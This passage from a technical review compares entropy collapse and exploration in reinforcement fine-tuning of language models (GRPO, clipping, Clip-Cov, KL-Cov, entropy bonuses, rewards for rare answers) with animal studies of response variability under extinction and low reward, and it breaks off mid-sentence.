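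All these derivations treat each context as if it had its own logits. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from a change to a single logit and builds up to a whole GRPO update. In a real model, all contexts share the same parameters, so an update for one problem also alters the answers to others. Jin and colleagues found that training lowered the model's entropy even over the text of prompts, including prompts outside mathematics. Separate logits could not produce this effect, because the model reads prompts but does not write them.

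Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, calculated the covariance from the actual logit changes over the whole vocabulary between successive saved versions of a model, rather than estimating it from advantages. In 95.5 percent of cases, excluding one failed run, this calculation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall. The figure supports the basic formula, though always predicting a fall might also score well if entropy fell in most cases.

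Random rewards provide another test of the covariance explanation. If a coin toss sets each reward to 1 or 0, no answer has a higher expected advantage than any other, so the covariance is zero on average and entropy should stay constant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that entropy changed, and that the change interacted with clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* treats clipping as a separate influence on entropy.

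The covariance account explains well why entropy falls rather than rises, at least when the model's favored answers are mostly correct. But the version based on advantages is poor at predicting how much entropy a particular update will remove.

### Which uncertainty disappears

A fall in entropy can mean that a model has stopped making mistakes, that it words its solutions more uniformly or that it has dropped some correct methods. Yu and colleagues separate mistakes from the rest by splitting the entropy of whole answers exactly:

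total entropy = uncertainty over right or wrong + (share correct × entropy among correct answers) + (share wrong × entropy among wrong answers)

In the three-answer example, the first update reduces the uncertainty over right or wrong from 0.611 to 0.537 nats, slightly more than the fall in total entropy. The last term is zero because there is only one wrong answer. The entropy among correct answers falls from 0.410 to 0.378 nats, but its weighted contribution rises slightly because the model is right more often. Most of the uncertainty lost at this stage is the kind a user would want the model to lose, even though B is already becoming rarer.

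Researchers usually log policy entropy as an average over tokens, which doesn't split in quite this way but has a similar ambiguity. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and found higher token entropy in wrong answers than in correct ones in all 12 models. The difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 when they compared answers to the same problems. A model can therefore lose entropy by answering more problems correctly, even if the average entropy within each group of answers stays the same. For example, if wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.3 and correct ones 0.2, going from 40 to 80 percent correct would lower the overall average from 0.26 to 0.22.

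*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) likewise traces the early gains in accuracy to falling entropy in wrong answers. Later gains depended more on strengthening uncertain tokens in otherwise predictable answers. The steep early fall in entropy that Cui and colleagues observed may therefore be partly harmless.

Some of this loss is probably harmful. Yu and colleagues also sorted valid correct solutions by their main strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy of the distribution over strategies. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while A and B in the example count as 1.51 before the update and 1.46 after it. The effective number fell at least somewhat in every trained model for which they could report it. They had only one run per model and algorithm, so the size of the loss under any particular algorithm is uncertain.

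Jin and colleagues found that the diversity of a model's answers rose and fell with its entropy during training, but this correlation alone does not show how much of the lost diversity was in methods and how much in wording. They also found that GRPO raised the probabilities the model assigned to both its correct and its wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's certainty became a worse guide to whether it was right.

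Low entropy did not always go with poor results, either. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the GTPO algorithm drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The models still solved 61 and 71 percent of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 when giving only their most probable answer. That test does not measure coverage, so it does not show how many other correct solutions the models could still produce.

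## What does each learner do when reward stops coming?

Animals usually vary their behavior more when food stops, and if it doesn't return they eventually stop responding. A language model trained with GRPO does neither when all its sampled answers to a problem are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so the failures have no effect on the model. Wrong answers change it only when another answer in the same group is correct, or when developers use a rule that penalizes wrong answers directly.

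### Rats without food

Antonitis's rats had come to poke their noses at only one or a few places along the slot. When he stopped the food, their pokes spread out again. The pokes converged when he restored the food and spread when he withdrew it a second time, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain the changes.

In 2001, Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs examined which behavior becomes more common in extinction. Their rats made three responses per trial on two levers near the food dispenser and a key at the back of the chamber, so 27 sequences were possible. One group earned food only for pressing the left lever, the key and the right lever in that order. A second group earned food only for sequences that made up no more than 5 percent of its recent behavior, and a third group was yoked to the second.

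Over four sessions without food, all three groups of rats responded less and less. The sequences that had been most common during training remained the most common, but the rarest ones made up a slightly larger share of trials than before. For example, a favorite sequence might fall from 40 to 36 percent of trials while a rare one rises from 0.5 to 1 percent.

Some of the variety in extinction is older behavior coming back, as when Hou tried three previously rewarded movements at the start of session 15. In *Resurgence of Response Sequences during Extinction in Rats Shows a Primacy Effect*, Reed and Morgan (2006) taught rats several three-response sequences one after another. When the food stopped, the rats returned to sequences from earlier training, especially those they had learned first.

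Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, recorded both the increase in variety and the decline in responding. Six rats had five levers in a row, but only the middle one produced milk. After 15 sessions, the researchers moved the rats to a chamber with a different smell and appearance and gave no milk for six sessions. U rose in every rat, from a range of 0.1 to 1.3 bits to a range of 1.1 to 2 bits. The paper does not divide U by its maximum, which is 2.32 bits for five levers. Doing so gives ranges of about 0.04 to 0.56 and 0.47 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

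A second experiment makes it less likely that these rats spread their presses across the levers only because the middle lever had lost its advantage. Six other rats could earn milk on any lever, and most still came to prefer one or two. When the milk stopped, U rose in all six, from about 1.5 bits in most rats to about 2.

The new chamber could have caused some of the increase, because no group stayed in the old chamber without milk. When the six rats in the second experiment returned to the old chamber, still without milk, U fell back toward its training level in all of them, though by only 0.01 or 0.02 bits in two.

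Responding also declined sharply. In the first experiment, the rats pressed the middle lever between 3 and 20 times a minute during training. By the sixth session without milk, most pressed it less than once every two minutes. An animal that has almost stopped responding has little chance of finding something that works, even if its few remaining responses are varied. Neuringer suggests that the variability caused by extinction lasts a few sessions at most, whereas a schedule that rewards variation can maintain variability indefinitely.

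### People without points

People also vary more in extinction, but how much more depends on what earned reward before. In *Extinction-Induced Variability in Human Behavior* (Kinloch, Foster and McEwan, 2009), 11 adults earned points for pressing a space bar if they waited a minimum time between presses. They soon settled close to the required wait. When the points stopped for ten minutes, they all varied their waits more than at the end of training. The increase was larger for those trained with several different waiting times, and two of them paused for more than 200 seconds.

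Kinloch and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students typed sequences on three keys and saw the word "Correct" when a sequence was sufficiently rare. When this feedback stopped, their sequences became less varied. One proposed explanation is that rats tend to repeat a sequence immediately after earning food for it, so stopping the food removes a source of repetition that the students did not have. The students also lost the reward for varying, which should reduce variability if reward had been maintaining it.

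### When reward becomes unlikely

Extinction changes many things at once, including how often an animal eats and how frustrated it is. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010), in *Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation*, kept these more constant by mixing likely and unlikely rewards within a session. Six pigeons pecked a colored circle on a touchscreen, and each peck on it had a 20 percent chance of ending the trial. The circle's color indicated the probability that the trial would end with food, which was 100, 35.3, 12.5, 4.4, 1.5 or 0.6 percent.

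The birds made about 80,000 pecks each over 66 sessions. Their pecks spread out more horizontally when food was less likely. The spread did not differ detectably between food probabilities of 100 and 12.5 percent, but it increased clearly from 12.5 to 4.4 percent and by a smaller amount below that. The time between pecks also became more variable, while the duration of each peck did not.

The share of pecks that hit the circle showed no consistent change, so the birds were not just missing it more often. Vertical spread changed in the opposite direction and was greatest when food was certain. Stahlman and colleagues attribute this to the food cup below the screen drawing some pecks downward.

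Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011) later varied the size of the reward as well, in *The modulation of operant variation by the probability, magnitude, and delay*. Food came with a probability of 12.5 or 4.4 percent, and the bird could eat for 2.8 or 25.2 seconds. The standard deviation of the pecks' horizontal position was 57.2 pixels when the reward was both small and unlikely. It averaged 41.2 pixels in the other three conditions, so a large reward offset the effect of a low probability.

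Multiplying the probability of reward by the eating time gives the average eating time per trial. This average was 0.12 seconds for the small, unlikely reward and between 0.35 and 3.15 seconds for the other three. The birds may therefore have varied their behavior more only when the average fell below some level between 0.12 and 0.35 seconds.

But the average amount of food cannot be the only influence, because delay also affected the spread. In a second experiment, Stahlman and Blaisdell sometimes delayed the food by four seconds without changing its size or probability. The spread was 46.0 pixels when food was immediate and had a probability of 12.5 percent, but averaged 80.1 pixels in the other three conditions. Delaying the less likely reward did not increase the spread further.

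These results help explain why earlier studies often found only small effects of making food less frequent. Here, reducing the probability of a small reward from 100 to 12.5 percent would have shown no effect. Stahlman and colleagues suggest that varying makes sense when reward is unlikely, because the animal loses little by changing a poor method and has more to gain from finding a better source of food. But the variation need not be a deliberate strategy, since the same laboratory found that pigeons' pecks also spread out as food became less likely when pecking did not affect whether food came.

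### When every answer in a group fails

When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the reward doesn't make those answers less likely or any alternative more likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all eight answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. The table shows how often a group is mixed, meaning it contains both correct and wrong answers.

| Chance of solving the problem | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight correct | Average number of groups needed to get a mixed one |
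|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% | about 0% | 125 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% | about 0% | 13 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% | about 0% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 90% | about 0% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 1.8 |

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts thus learns nothing from about 12 of every 13 groups. Its behavior on that problem can still change, because updates from other problems alter the same parameters. Success on other problems may therefore make a model's attempts less varied on a problem it has never solved.

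GRPO also keeps no record of earlier success. Suppose a model solved a problem 80 percent of the time, and then the checking program began to reject every answer. A rat in a similar position would still expect food, but GRPO would compare the failed answers only with one another and leave the model unchanged.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), behaves more like an animal in extinction in this case. It trains a second network to predict the reward and measures advantages against that prediction. If the network still predicted 0.8, each failure would have an advantage of roughly −0.8, which would push the model away from the answers that used to work. As the prediction fell toward zero, so would the penalty. The push would therefore be temporary, like the variability of animals in extinction.

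### Dynamic sampling

Groups with no variation in reward take up space in a training batch without helping the model learn. Dynamic sampling, which Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues introduced in *DAPO* (2025), discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling problems until the batch is filled with mixed groups. In *DAPO*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 42 percent on AIME 2024 without dynamic sampling and 50 percent with it. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes, so the comparison does not show what it would achieve alone.

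Under GRPO, discarding these groups loses no reward signal, but it changes which problems determine each update. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts enters training only about once in 125 draws, and problems of medium difficulty fill most of the batch. Updates also become larger on average, because groups with zero advantage no longer dilute them.

The discarded groups still contain information that GRPO cannot use. A group of eight wrong answers contains eight attempts to avoid, and a group of eight correct answers may include several different methods. A developer who filters out both kinds of group before applying another learning rule loses this information.

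Nor does filtering prevent entropy collapse, since Cui and colleagues saw it in experiments that already dropped such groups.

### Training only on wrong answers

In a mixed group, GRPO does make the wrong answers less likely. Xinyu Zhu, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. Training only raised the probability of correct answers in one condition and only lowered the probability of wrong answers in another.

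Only penalizing wrong answers improved pass@k over the base model at every k up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Only rewarding correct answers improved pass@1 but reduced pass@k at large k. Entropy stayed high when training penalized wrong answers and fell quickly when it rewarded correct ones, as Hao and colleagues also found.

Part of the advantage at large k could come from lucky guesses. On AIME 2025, one of the tests, uniform guessing would solve about 23 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and a more varied model benefits more from such luck. But guessing cannot explain the improvement at k = 1.

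Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to where the lost probability goes. When a policy gradient update penalizes one token, it lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability.

| Token | Before | After penalizing A | After penalizing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.438 | 0.710 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.441 | 0.263 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.026 |
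| Entropy (nats) | 0.898 | 0.977 | 0.690 |

Penalizing A, the most common token, raises entropy, but most of the probability A loses goes to B. C also becomes more likely, though it drops from a third as likely as B to about a quarter as likely. The search therefore widens mainly toward alternatives that were already likely. Penalizing a rare token such as C lowers entropy, as Hao and colleagues' formula predicts.

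Zhu and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training but gave correct answers only a tenth of their usual weight. This improved pass@k overall compared with standard methods. Both of their models came from the Qwen family and could already solve many of the problems, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would affect a model that almost never succeeds.

### Is this like extinction?

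The phrase "negative reinforcement" is misleading here. Zhu and colleagues use it for making wrong answers less likely, which is closer to what psychologists call punishment. In psychology, negative reinforcement means strengthening a behavior by removing something unpleasant, as when a rat presses a lever more often because pressing turns off a shock.

GRPO does not distinguish punishment from withheld reward. A reward of −1 for a wrong answer resembles punishment and a reward of 0 resembles extinction, but both produce the same advantages in a group with both right and wrong answers. The difference mattered when Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers, because they did not subtract a group mean. Giving −1 to each of eight wrong answers makes them all less likely, whereas giving them 0 would have no effect.

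Penalizing a model most resembles extinction in its effect on which alternatives become more common. Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs found that rats largely kept their old order of preference during extinction, and a penalized model also shifts mostly toward what it already favored. But the rats' rarest sequences gained the most relative to their earlier frequency, while in the three-token example the rarer alternative gained less than the more common one.

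Training on wrong answers is also more selective than extinction, which withholds food whatever the animal does. It makes wrong answers less likely and lets correct ones become more common, so it is closer to a lag schedule, which withholds food for repeated responses but still gives it for others.

A rat can also stop pressing, but a model has to produce an answer each time it receives a problem. If its answers keep failing and the rule keeps penalizing them, probability keeps moving to other answers, whether or not they make sense.

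## Does holding entropy up during training restore exploration?

Changing the update rule can reliably keep a model's entropy from collapsing. The evidence that this makes the model more accurate is much less certain, since the improvement was large in one set of experiments and close to zero in others. The evidence that it helps a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts is somewhat better, but much of that benefit seems to come from keeping solutions that standard training would have lost.

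None of the remedies below changes the reward itself.

### Entropy bonuses

The most direct remedy adds entropy to the quantity that training maximizes:

objective = expected reward + α × policy entropy

The coefficient α sets the weight of the entropy bonus. The bonus changes the logit of each option a in proportion to −π(a)(log π(a) + H), where H is the entropy at that position. In the earlier example, the model gave answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.1 and C with 0.3, and only C was wrong. The bonus changes their logits in the proportions −0.23, +0.14 and +0.09. This raises the probability of B, the rare correct answer, but also of C, because the bonus doesn't depend on the reward. For the same reason, the bonus still changes the model when every answer in a group is wrong. The other remedies only limit or reweight changes caused by the rewards.

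A suitable entropy coefficient α is hard to find. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a coefficient of 0.001 reduced entropy collapse, but 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses 0.001 for the version with an entropy bonus.

He et al. (2025) proposed an adaptive version of the entropy bonus, in which the developer sets a minimum entropy. At each training step where entropy is below the minimum, the bonus is on and its coefficient grows by a fixed amount. When entropy is at or above the minimum, the bonus is off and the stored coefficient shrinks by the same amount per step. If entropy falls below the minimum again, the bonus resumes at whatever strength remains.

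Jin and colleagues tried two minimum entropy levels. Training ended at an entropy of 0.197 with a minimum of 0.2, and at 0.309 with a minimum of 0.366, which was the model's entropy before training. The method prevented collapse in both cases but did not always hold entropy at the chosen level.

### Clipping

When GRPO reuses a batch of answers, the model's probabilities after the first update differ from those that produced the answers. The algorithm tracks the difference for each token:

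ratio = current probability / probability when the model wrote the answer

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high if its advantage is positive, or drops below 1 − ε_low if its advantage is negative. Developers usually set both ε_high and ε_low to 0.2. Clipping has no effect on the first update of a batch, when every ratio is 1.

DAPO, the method that introduced dynamic sampling, raises ε_high to 0.28 and leaves ε_low at 0.2 because the upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. With the usual ε_high of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. If a rare token's probability rose exactly to the limit in each of ten batches, it would go from 0.01 to 0.062 with the usual setting and to 0.118 with DAPO's.

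*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* explains why the two limits have opposite effects. At most positions, a language model strongly favors one token. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before training and at 92 percent after 360 steps. A small change in that token's probability is a large proportional change for the alternatives. A rise from 0.98 to 0.985 cuts their combined probability by a quarter, and a fall to 0.975 raises it by a quarter.

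The tokens that cross either limit are therefore mostly rare. Clipping at the upper limit stops rewards from making these tokens more common, which would have raised entropy, and clipping at the lower limit stops penalties from making them even rarer, which would have lowered entropy.

Training with random rewards can test this explanation because the rewards don't depend on correctness, so clipping should be the main thing that changes entropy. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, tightening the upper clipping limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Entropy also fell under random rewards in Llama and Olmo models. As the explanation predicts, it stayed roughly constant in a model with untrained weights, which favors no token strongly.

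Correct rewards themselves also lower entropy. Removing the upper limit while keeping the lower one made entropy rise under random rewards. Entropy still fell under correct rewards, but by less than with both limits.

A further experiment tested the explanation with correct rewards and the AdamW optimizer, which the mathematical analysis leaves out. After one ordinary update of Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers made four identical copies and gave each a second update with no clipping, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. Adding the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 or 0.0006, depending on whether the upper limit was also active. Adding the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015. These changes from a single update are tiny, but their directions match the theory.

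Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern over whole training runs. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy ended at 0.018. It ended at 0.54 with DAPO's higher upper limit, at 0.047 with a tighter lower limit of 0.12, and at 0.016 with a looser lower limit of 0.28. Without clipping, it ended at 0.067, which is consistent with the upper limit normally having the stronger effect.

An entropy of 0.54 is well above the model's level before training, so DAPO's change can overshoot, and it has no target to bring entropy back to. It also lets common tokens rise further, so a token with probability 0.75 can now reach 0.96 before clipping instead of 0.9. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, therefore make the upper limit looser for rare tokens and tighter for common ones. They also vary the limits during training, for example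 by raising entropy in the first half and letting it fall in the second. They report better results than existing methods on several benchmarks, which suggests that the best level of entropy may change over a run.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain only the few tokens that Cui and colleagues estimate lower entropy most. The estimate multiplies the deviations of a token's log-probability and advantage from their batch averages. Clip-Cov randomly selects a small number of tokens whose products lie within a chosen range and removes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps all tokens in the update but penalizes the small share with the largest products, based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones.

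A product can be large and positive because a common token had a high advantage or because a rare token had a low one. The largest products probably come mostly from rare tokens in wrong answers. If policy entropy is 0.3, the average log-probability of a sampled token is about −0.3, so even a token with probability 1 is just 0.3 above average. Its product can't exceed about 0.8, because the highest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65. A token with a probability of 0.01 is 4.3 below average, so an advantage of −0.8 gives a product of 3.4, slightly above the average for Cui and colleagues' top 0.2 percent of tokens.

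Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this calculation. In the two models they trained with GRPO, the top 1 percent of tokens accounted for 83 and 92 percent of the positive products within wrong answers, but only about 10 percent within correct ones. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov may therefore work mainly by protecting rare tokens from penalties, much as the lower clipping limit does. Cui and colleagues put more emphasis on common tokens with high advantages when explaining why entropy falls.

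Jin and colleagues tested whether it matters which tokens a method removes. Their control removed the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. Entropy ended at 0.058 with random choice and 0.209 with Clip-Cov, so choosing tokens by their products helped keep entropy up. Average accuracy on mathematics was almost the same, at 44.9 percent with random choice and 45.0 percent with Clip-Cov.

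### Reweighting positive advantages

Jin and colleagues' own remedy is to multiply the loss of every token with a positive advantage by a weight λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the model learns only from wrong answers, and with λ = 1, the update is ordinary GRPO. The method builds on the earlier finding that training on wrong answers keeps entropy high while training on correct ones makes it collapse.

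They tried three ways of setting λ. One kept it at 0 for the first half of training and then raised it steadily to 1. Another raised it from 0 to 1 over successive passes through the training problems. The third started it at 0 and, after each step, added 0.05 if entropy was at or above a target of 0.2 and subtracted 0.05 if it was below. Entropy rose and then gradually declined under the two fixed schedules, but stayed near 0.2 under the third.

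### Does accuracy improve?

verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, lists Cui and colleagues' results on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average was 45.8 percent with GRPO, 47.2 with the raised upper limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. For Qwen2.5-7B, the four averages were much closer, at 38.6, 38.8, 40.4 and 40.6.

The listed averages differ from the simple means of the seven scores. For the 32B model, the simple means are 45.2, 46.5, 50.6 and 51.6, and the order is unchanged. For the 7B model, the order of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov reverses, with Clip-Cov at 41.7 and KL-Cov at 41.1.

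The benefit was also uneven across tests. KL-Cov raised the 32B model's score by 15.0 points on AIME24 and 14.6 on AIME25, but by 0.4 on MATH-500. Raising the upper limit lowered the MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2. With both models, Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on AMC, another set of competition problems, contrary to the page's claim of improvements on all the benchmarks.

Once GRPO's entropy had leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. This gap, along with the model's longer answers and better scores, is verl's evidence that the model explored more freely. But the scores measure accuracy, and a model can become more accurate by using the same methods more reliably.

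Jin and colleagues compared a wider range of remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled 64 answers per problem, so the results include both accuracy and coverage.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy, mathematics (%) | Pass@64, mathematics (%) | Pass@64, coding and instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.3 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
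| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| Adaptive bonus, minimum 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.7 | 51.1 |
| Raised upper limit | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 51.6 |
| Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.19 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 49.9 |
| No positive advantages | 0.88 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

Entropy differed widely between these models, but no remedy raised average accuracy more than 0.7 points above GRPO with four updates, and several lowered it. Another method that adds an entropy term to the advantages reached 45.5 percent, even though its entropy ended at 0.017. KL-Cov, the best method for Cui and colleagues' 32B model, scored below GRPO here.

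Model size could explain part of the disagreement, since Cui and colleagues also found much smaller gains with a 7B model. But results from a single large model are weak evidence that the remedies work better in larger models, especially as neither table gives a range over repeated runs.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy* reports average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under each setting. Removing the upper clipping limit left accuracy almost unchanged, at 38.2 percent compared with 38.0. Removing the lower limit reduced it to 35.6 percent.

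Yu and colleagues compared six methods in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B and found no stable ranking. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3B (27.8 percent), and KL-Cov had the highest at 7B (35.7 percent). The benchmarks are so small that a few problems can decide the ranking. At 7B, KL-Cov solved five more of the 40 problems in AMC23 than DAPO did, and DAPO would have had the higher average without that benchmark.

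In one run, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov went from solving 60.8 percent of the MATH500 problems at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000, and it did not recover. (The paper's main table lists 72.8 percent for step 3,600, and the difference is unexplained.) The model's responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent.

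Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself. Once nearly every answer was wrong, most groups provided no learning signal for GRPO, and most updates contained no tokens for Clip-Cov to remove. Clip-Cov had no way to supply useful updates, because it can only weaken harmful ones. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once at each size, so this failure does not show that Clip-Cov is generally unstable.

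### Does the model find more solutions?

The clipping experiments are the clearest evidence that a remedy can improve coverage. Removing the upper clipping limit raised average pass@32 from 53.5 to 58.5 percent, with standard deviations of about 2.7 points over the three runs. On AIME24, pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2 percent. Average accuracy hardly changed, so the model solved a wider range of problems with about the same overall share of correct answers.

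The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with 15 combinations of the two limits. Models with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32, but entropy had no clear relationship with accuracy. This could explain why studies that report only accuracy disagree about the value of high entropy.

Jin and colleagues' results also favor the remedies on mathematics. Every remedy in the table had a higher pass@64 than GRPO with four updates per batch, and Clip-Cov had the highest. But GRPO with one update per batch did better than most of the remedies, so much of the lost coverage may come from reusing each batch, which developers can avoid.

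On MATH500, for example, the base model solved 95.6 percent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO with four updates reduced this to 90.8 percent, a loss of 24 problems. Clip-Cov reached 95.8 percent, but GRPO with one update reached 96.8 percent. On this test, Clip-Cov mostly prevented a loss rather than solving problems that the base model could not.

The remedies did not preserve coverage outside mathematics. The base model had the highest average pass@64 on the coding and instruction-following tests, and every remedy in the table scored below ordinary GRPO, with the highest-entropy model scoring lowest. Most of the loss was in instruction following, where pass@64 fell from 80.5 percent in the base model to 62.1 percent in the model trained without positive advantages. Higher entropy may have led the models to break instructions in more ways.

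Entropy did not correlate consistently with coverage across model families either. In Jin and colleagues' Qwen models, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59, but in models trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was negative on four of the five.

Very low entropy can reduce pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, even when accuracy holds up. GTPO still solved most MATH500 problems with its entropy near zero, but it had the lowest pass@64 that Yu and colleagues reported at either model size. Its pass@64 was 85.6 percent at 3B and 89.6 percent at 7B, compared with 92.8 and 94.8 percent for the base models.

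Yu and colleagues' count of solution strategies comes closer to measuring exploration, because it ignores differences in wording. They calculated how much of the base model's effective number of strategies remained after training:

| Method | Strategies kept, 3B (%) | Strategies kept, 7B (%) | Pass@64, 3B (%) | Pass@64, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 94.2 | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
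| DAPO | 91.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0 | 93.5 | 93.2 | not given |
| KL-Cov | 94.8 | 92.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| GTPO | 83.7 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov kept slightly more strategies than GRPO at both model sizes, while DAPO kept slightly fewer despite its raised upper limit. Models that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, but this pattern is based on only six trained models at 3B and five at 7B. KL-Cov's advantage over GRPO in pass@64 is three problems out of 500 at 3B and five at 7B. These differences are too small to establish that either method preserves exploration better.

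There is even weaker evidence that any of these remedies leads a model to a solution it could not already produce. Suppose a base model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts. It has about a 6 percent chance of finding that solution at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the rate to one in 20, the chance rises to about 96 percent. Pass@64 would then rise sharply, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

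## What happens when a language model's reward pays for variety?

Entropy bonuses, clipping limits and the other remedies above change how a model learns from its rewards, but every correct answer still gets a reward of 1. Similarly, pigeons in the yoked condition got no extra food for varying their pecks. Page and Neuringer's pigeons varied their pecks much more when food depended on variety, so an obvious next step is to make a model's reward depend on variety too.

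In 2025, several groups trained language models with rewards for variety. The rewards improved accuracy in most experiments and coverage in many, but part of the improvement came from slowing a decline that stopping training earlier would also have avoided.

### Matching rewards to schedules

The comparison with the yoked condition applies only to a model's choice among correct answers, because a yoked bird could get food whatever it pecked, whereas a model earns nothing for a wrong answer. Schwartz's first task is a closer match, because 70 sequences earned the same food and all others ended in a timeout. Each of his birds settled on one dominant sequence, much as GRPO tends to strengthen the correct answer a model already favors.

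| What earns reward | Closest animal schedule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct answer, always 1 | Schwartz's first task | The model gives many answers at once |
| More for correct answers that are improbable for the model | Machado's percentile schedule | The ranking uses the model's probabilities, not its past behavior |
| A bonus for final answers seldom given so far in training | Denney and Neuringer's threshold schedule | The counts never fade, so an old answer cannot become rare again |
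| A penalty for final answers that recur within a group | Lag schedule | The rule compares simultaneous answers, not successive ones |
| Quality multiplied by difference from the rest of the group | Mook's schedule, which rewarded varied sequences only if they began with two right presses | A trained classifier decides what counts as different |
| 1 for a whole group if any answer in it is correct | None | The rule does not compare the answers with one another |

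These rewards come from the mathematics of exploration and from analyses of GRPO. Comparing them to animal reinforcement schedules is an interpretation, and their design does not rely on it.

### Paying more for rare correct answers

In the earlier example, a model gave the correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 and the wrong answer C with probability 0.3. Suppose a correct answer now earns 1 minus its probability, and the training program holds that amount fixed for the step. The average reward is then 0.33.

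| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Logit change | Probability after | Probability after the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.4 | 0.07 | +0.042 | 0.624 | 0.675 |
| B, correct | 0.9 | 0.57 | +0.057 | 0.106 | 0.097 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −0.33 | −0.099 | 0.271 | 0.228 |

B now gains probability instead of losing it, but entropy still falls slightly, from 0.898 to 0.886, because C becomes rarer. Accuracy rises from 70 to 73 percent. It rose to 77 percent under the ordinary reward, so protecting B slows learning somewhat.

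The two rewards differ more over many updates. When rarity is rewarded, A receives less reward than B whenever A is more common, so the two would each approach a probability of one half as C disappeared. Entropy would settle at ln 2, or 0.693. Under the ordinary reward, the gap between A and B keeps growing as long as C has any probability left. Rewarding rarity therefore produces the frequency-dependent selection that Machado proposed for pigeons.

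*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested a reward of this kind on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Proofs suit this test because one theorem can have many valid proofs. The researchers first trained a model with ordinary GRPO, using 32 attempts per theorem, and examined the correct proofs for the first 800 theorems. Training had usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but the rarest proofs, like B in the example, almost never became more likely.

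Their alternative ranks all the attempts in a group by probability, starting with the most probable. A wrong proof still earns 0, and a correct one earns

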